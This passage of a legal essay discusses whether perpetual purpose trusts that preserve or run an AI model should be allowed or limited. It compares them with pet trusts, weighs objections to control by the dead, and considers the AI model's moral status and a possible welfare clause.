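Lawyers can already write most of the trust Anna wants. In June 2026 Crawford argued that the law should restrict such trusts and supervise them more closely. She thinks trusts to maintain AI companions are most likely valid today, but she calls them a limiting case. They fit badly into law that developed to protect people like Clara.

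### Crawford's objections

Crawford argues that trust law now puts settlors' wishes ahead of beneficiaries' protection. In her view, this change displaces people who hold rights, concentrates discretion in trustees and raises concerns about how wealth is distributed. She doesn't want to abolish purpose trusts, however. She sees the beneficiary principle as a means of enforcement, and thinks purpose trusts spread because that principle had limitations.

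How serious these objections are depends on what the trustee has to do. Suppose one settlor pays for a dormant archive, for which the trustee keeps three copies of a model and checks and tests them once a year, at $15,500 including all professional fees. Another pays $192,019 a year to rent an eight-chip cluster, on which a larger model writes to itself day and night, although nobody reads the results.

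Neither trust takes away a right that a relative already had, since a living owner may spend her money as she likes. But if Anna had put the money in trust for Clara, Clara could have demanded accounts and sued for her own benefit, and now she can't. Crawford argues in her other 2026 article that enforcement by proxies frees trustees from accountability to beneficiaries, and Ellen is a proxy who has no beneficiary to represent.

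The trustee's discretion is a small problem for the archive, because a stored file either matches its hash or doesn't. The cluster's trustee has much more discretion. It chooses what the model writes about and how many interruptions to tolerate, and no user will ever complain.

Chang's *Economic Analysis of Trust Law* describes a recent turn towards studying how trusts worsen inequality, and Kades (2023) counts dynastic wealth among the problems that trusts cause. A family trust keeps each generation of heirs rich, but a trust for a model creates no class of idle heirs because it spends its money on electricity, chips and professional fees. The better objection is that only rich people can direct resources this way, and that some of them will waste those resources. Eight busy chips use about as much electricity as eight American homes, though the archive uses almost none.

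### The case for allowing them

Anna may run her model for nobody while she is alive, so it can seem arbitrary to stop her paying for the same thing after her death. George Bernard Shaw wanted part of his estate to pay for a new alphabet for English. In 1957 an English judge held that the gift failed because its purpose wasn't charitable. Shaw's biographer St John Ervine asked why a man should not "endow his hobby if that be his pleasure". A settlement later gave the project £8,300, which paid for a competition to design the alphabet and led to an edition of *Androcles and the Lion* printed in it, apparently without harming anyone.

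American legislatures have largely adopted Ervine's view. Ausness (2017), in *Non-Charitable Purpose Trusts*, attributes the growing acceptance of these trusts mainly to the Uniform Trust Code. Solicitors Journal's *Only people and horses* argues that England should do the same, because a law that makes exceptions for sentiment about horses and dogs could also allow carefully defined private purposes, and doing so might attract wealth to the country.

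Lionel Smith (2018), in *Give the People What They Want?*, accepts that it seems harsh to defeat somebody's wish to leave money for a city's lost cats. But he distrusts the appeal to business, arguing that clients properly think about their own interests, so their wishes can't be the only basis for a legal system. This is a good answer to the argument about attracting wealth, but it doesn't explain why a trust for a horse should be valid and one for an AI model void.

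The law may allow trusts for animals because animals need the money for their care. Vokolek (2008), in *America Gets What it Wants*, thinks emotional attachment may be the main reason pet trusts spread, and cites a 2005 study in which 73 per cent of dog owners regarded their animals as something like a child or close relative. But she also points out that pets, unlike other property, can't be kept in storage while lawyers settle an estate. An AI model can be stored, and its files might still be perfectly usable if everyone forgot about the archive for ten years.

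People become attached to AI systems. Huntington, in *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, writes that millions of people turn to AI companions every day, and that the companions may reduce loneliness. She also warns that they can be addictive and emotionally abusive and can undermine human relationships, so a family might reasonably decide to leave Anna's switched off. Survivors may be attached too. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026) describes start-ups that use a dead person's emails, photographs and voice recordings to build a simulation for relatives to talk to. Survivors' attachment supports running a model when a relative asks for it, but it doesn't support the cluster, which no relative uses.

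The argument from preservation favours the archive even more clearly. Nobody in 2027 knows which models historians will want in 2127, a deleted file may be gone for good, and storage is cheap. Running the cluster would add only the model's unread writing to what the stored files already preserve.

### Whether an enforcer is good enough

Defenders of purpose trusts also have to show that an enforcer can replace a beneficiary. Smith doesn't think one can. He imagines an enforcer called Jane. She gains nothing by suing the trustee, and nobody can force her to sue. On his account, appointing Jane only moves the original problem from the trustee to her, and appointing someone to watch Jane would move it again.

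Nobody can force an ordinary beneficiary to sue either, but she has her own money at stake. Simmons, who supports purpose trusts, admits the difficulty. If a trustee lets a poodle die of neglect and the enforcer does nothing, the poodle can't sue the enforcer, and it leaves no estate that could. He concludes that the law must hold enforcers accountable.

South Dakota partly does this by making the enforcer a fiduciary, but somebody still has to tell the court when the enforcer has failed. Outsiders have some reason to do so in the case of the archive, because a historian who asks for the files and receives nothing will notice. With the cluster, a dishonest trustee and a lazy enforcer could leave the machines off for decades without anyone noticing, although it is unclear whether anyone would then have lost anything except the money.

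### The case against control by the dead

Austin Scott, whose treatise was long the standard work on American trust law, wrote that public policy should not let dead people control their property "to this extent". Simmons, citing Adam Hirsch, notes that the treatise's current editor has deleted the passage. The deletion shows that expert opinion has changed, but it doesn't answer Scott's objection. Lewis Simes raised a similar objection in a 1955 book on the dead hand, arguing that the world's wealth should be "controlled by its living members and not by the dead".

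In *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, the philosopher Barry Lam (2019) imagines a country where people can leave instructions for casting their vote in every future election. He argues that we would reject such a system because the dead don't have to live with the results and can't learn what has changed. He sees no good reason to treat wealth differently. A company's founder can't require it to keep manufacturing in her hometown after she dies. Yet when a donor offered Paul Smith's College in New York $20 million to rescue its finances if it added her name to its own, courts stopped the college from accepting because the man who had left it the land had forbidden a change of name.

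The standard reply treats a bequest as a delayed gift. If Anna may give Clara money today or next year, she may also give it on the day she dies, with conditions attached. Lam answers that this argument assumes ownership survives death, which most societies have not accepted. He cites Max Weber's observation that only republican Rome and English law have allowed almost complete freedom to leave property by will. Other philosophers defend dead people's wishes by arguing that the dead can still be harmed or wronged. For example, it seems wrong to promise a dying man that you will give his locket to his grandson and then keep it. Lam replies that the man no longer exists and so cannot be harmed, and that the interests of the living explain whatever we think we owe him.

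Lam's argument, if it works, would also invalidate many family trusts and restrictions on charitable gifts. It doesn't fully fit Anna's case, because she can give up her money while she is alive and so needn't rely on any right to leave property by will. But her instructions will burden people in 2150 whether she gives the money during her life or by will, so the part of the argument about that burden still applies to her.

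Freedom can be an argument for or against allowing these trusts. If Anna ties up the money forever, nobody who holds it later will be free to decide its use, as she was. Alexander's *The Dead Hand and the Law of Trusts in the Nineteenth Century* treats this conflict as a basic paradox of liberal property law.

The archive requires a few disks and some professional time from later generations, who may use the files or ignore them. If Anna was wrong about its value, little is wasted. The cluster takes chips and power that living people could use, and Anna can't know in 2027 how scarce either will be in 2150. Victoria Haneman raised this kind of problem in a 2024 Jotwell review of an article on estate planning and climate change, where she wrote that perpetual trusts "lock in one person's preference" without accounting for inevitable change.

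Two lawyers have suggested a way around the problem that dead settlors can't know about later events. One of them, on the McGuireWoods law firm's podcast *Legacy Planning Once Removed*, discusses an AI system that the settlor trains to carry out her wishes for ever, perhaps as a trustee or decision-maker. Even if the law allowed this, it would answer only half of Lam's objection, because the system could learn about events in 2150 but Anna would still have no stake in the result. It might also strengthen her control, since a written deed gradually goes out of date and leaves more to living people's judgment, while a system imitating Anna could issue new instructions every day.

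Smith's further objection concerns creditors. Suppose Anna puts $3 million into a purpose trust in 2027 and unexpectedly can't pay a builder in 2035. If she had kept the money, the builder could have claimed it. If she had given it to Clara, the builder couldn't have claimed it, but Clara could have spent it and Clara's creditors could have reached it. The trust reserves the money for Anna's purpose and puts it beyond her creditors' reach, unless she made the transfer to cheat them. Smith describes the result as a fund that nobody owns. A charitable trust does much the same, but the public gets something in return. Historians might benefit from the archive, but nobody benefits from the cluster.

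### What limits would do

Crawford proposes a new classification and name for purpose trusts, stricter fiduciary duties, more oversight, time limits, and caps on the resources a settlor may dedicate.

A separate legal category for these trusts would let legislatures stop borrowing rules that assume a beneficiary. One example is Delaware's procedure for filling vacancies, which might let David choose the trustee. Stricter duties would also be easy to justify for both the archive and the cluster. A legislature could forbid deeds that relieve the enforcer of fiduciary duties, which Delaware now permits, and require a judge to approve any release of the trustee.

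If a court reviewed the accounts every year for $5,000, the trust would need another $200,000 of endowment at a real return of 2.5 per cent. That would increase the archive's endowment by about a third but the cluster's by less than 3 per cent, so the burden would be heaviest for the archive, which needs oversight least. *A Proposal for Flexibility in Private and Public Express Trust Enforcement* (Gillen 2016) recommends a cheaper approach, in which courts could let additional people enforce a trust unless the settlor indicates otherwise. A historian whom the trustee had turned away could then ask the court for permission to enforce the trust, and the trust would pay nothing for oversight in years when nobody complained.

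A fixed 21-year limit would defeat the archive's purpose, because historians may not want the files until much later. A renewable limit seems better. Every 25 years, the trust could end unless a living person persuaded a court that it was still worth having. The archive would probably survive, since one interested university would be enough, while the cluster would be hard to justify at its first hearing. Renewal would satisfy Simes, because living people would decide whether the trust continued. Anna would lose the certainty she wanted from a perpetual trust, but a century of renewals might protect the Model better than one that no living person cares about.

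Caps are harder to design. A limit of $1 million would pay for the cluster for less than six years, but it would also leave the archive with more than a one-in-three chance of eventually running out of money, on the earlier assumptions about investment returns. Ausness's advice that clients who want a long-lasting trust "err on the side of generosity" is sensible given that risk. A cap on yearly spending would work better than one on the size of the fund, because it would let the archive keep a large reserve while still ruling out the cluster. South Dakota's power to reduce an excessive fund wouldn't rule out the cluster, because it applies only to money beyond what the purpose requires. If the purpose is to run eight chips for nobody, the money needed to run them isn't excessive.

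### What the trust does for the model

None of these arguments depends on the model having rights, because a purpose trust doesn't give it any. Ellen has standing, the trust company has duties and David has a claim to the remainder, but the Model has no standing and no interest that the law recognises. If a contractor destroyed the disks, the trustee would sue for the loss and pay any damages into the fund.

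Suppose the deed required the trustee to keep the Model for thirty years and then delete every copy. If that purpose was valid, Ellen would have to make sure the trustee deleted them, even if the Model still worked well and its output included requests to keep running. As enforcer, she has a duty to the purpose Anna chose and does not represent the Model. It is easy to mistake her for its representative because the purpose in Anna's actual deed happens to keep the Model in existence.

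### What pet trusts changed for animals

Animals are the best comparison because the law lets people provide for them while still treating them as property. Pet-trust statutes made an owner's plan enforceable, but they didn't let a dog own the money for its food or bring a claim.

Laws other than the pet trust statutes give animals some protection that other property lacks. Vokolek notes that cruelty laws can punish an owner for harming his own animal, and that no similar law protects other kinds of property from their owners. Courts have also sometimes recognised the bond between people and pets. In 1964 the Florida Supreme Court let a woman recover damages for her mental suffering after someone maliciously killed her dog, and in 1981 Hawaii's Supreme Court upheld an award to a family whose dog died in a state agency's care. Both decisions came before the Uniform Probate Code's section on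 pet trusts, so that section can't have caused them. The damages went to the owners, as they do under a Tennessee law of 2000 that compensates people for losing a pet's companionship.

A trust for an AI model can copy the structure of a pet trust, but the model has less legal protection than the animal. Under animal cruelty laws, a trustee who starves a pet may commit a crime whatever the trust deed permits. No equivalent law forbids a trustee to run a model on abusive messages all day.

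### Whether care can influence later courts

Someone who hopes these trusts can do more for an AI system could draw on Johanna Jacques's *Property and the Interests of Things* (2019). Jacques argues that a trust can give the property itself interests and a measure of legal agency, without making it a person. In her account, the trustee and even the beneficiaries of a family trust end up serving the property, because the settlor wanted to protect it from being divided or spent. The idea seems to fit Anna's trust even better, because no beneficiary competes with the Model.

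Jacques adds that these interests come from the settlor and aren't inherent in the thing, so they would include an interest in deletion if the settlor had ordered it. Even so, if enforcers spend fifty years telling judges what a model needs, judges may become more willing to accept that it has needs of its own. Vokolek saw a comparable change with pets, as courts and legislators increasingly acknowledged that people treat them as family. It would be hard to show that trusts caused such a change rather than reflected it.

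These trusts might instead make future judges more certain that models are things, because every deed like Anna's lists the model in a schedule of property and declares that the trustee owns it. Legislatures may decide first whether a model can be a legal person. Liebman (2026) examines "nonpersonhood statutes", laws that rule out legal personality for various non-human entities. Utah passed one in 2024 that covers both animals and AI. In a state with such a law, a model would not become a legal person however carefully a trustee maintained it.

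### If AI systems have moral status

An entity has moral status if people should consider it for its own sake, not just because somebody owns or likes it. Nobody knows whether any AI system has moral status. If some were found to have it, that would change what a good settlor should ask for, but the discovery alone wouldn't change a model's legal position, as the legal history of animals shows.

A trustee can fulfil a duty to maintain a model without treating it well. Anna's specimen deed requires the trustee to run the Model for any researcher who asks. If a researcher spent a month trying to distress the Model, the trustee would still have complied with the deed, and Ellen would have nothing to enforce. The deed also lets the trustee, a trust company, run any number of copies at once. If each running copy mattered morally, starting a hundred of them would be a serious decision.

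Continued running might not be in a model's interest either. If it involved something like suffering, a perpetual trust would fund that suffering forever, and the deed's ban on further training could stop anyone from relieving it. If running were good for the model, the cluster would no longer be a waste, because the model would benefit even if nobody read its output. Whether the cluster is a waste therefore depends heavily on whether running is good for the model, which nobody can yet establish. The model's own answers are weak evidence because its training shaped them.

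The archive is safer under this uncertainty, because files that no computer is running presumably can't suffer, and people who understand these systems better can decide later whether to start them. Storage may still be a loss to a model that would have benefited from running, but the trustee can reverse it, whereas neither deletion nor a century of suffering can be undone.

Anna could add a welfare clause letting an independent reviewer pause the Model, limit how people use it, or approve the smallest change needed to relieve apparent distress, while the trustee kept the original files untouched. The reviewer should have no connection with David or the trust company, both of whom could find a pause convenient. But such a clause would protect only a model whose user was rich enough to pay for a trust. Animal cruelty laws protect stray dogs as well as Leona Helmsley's Maltese, and if AI systems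 turn out to need protection, most will need a similar law.
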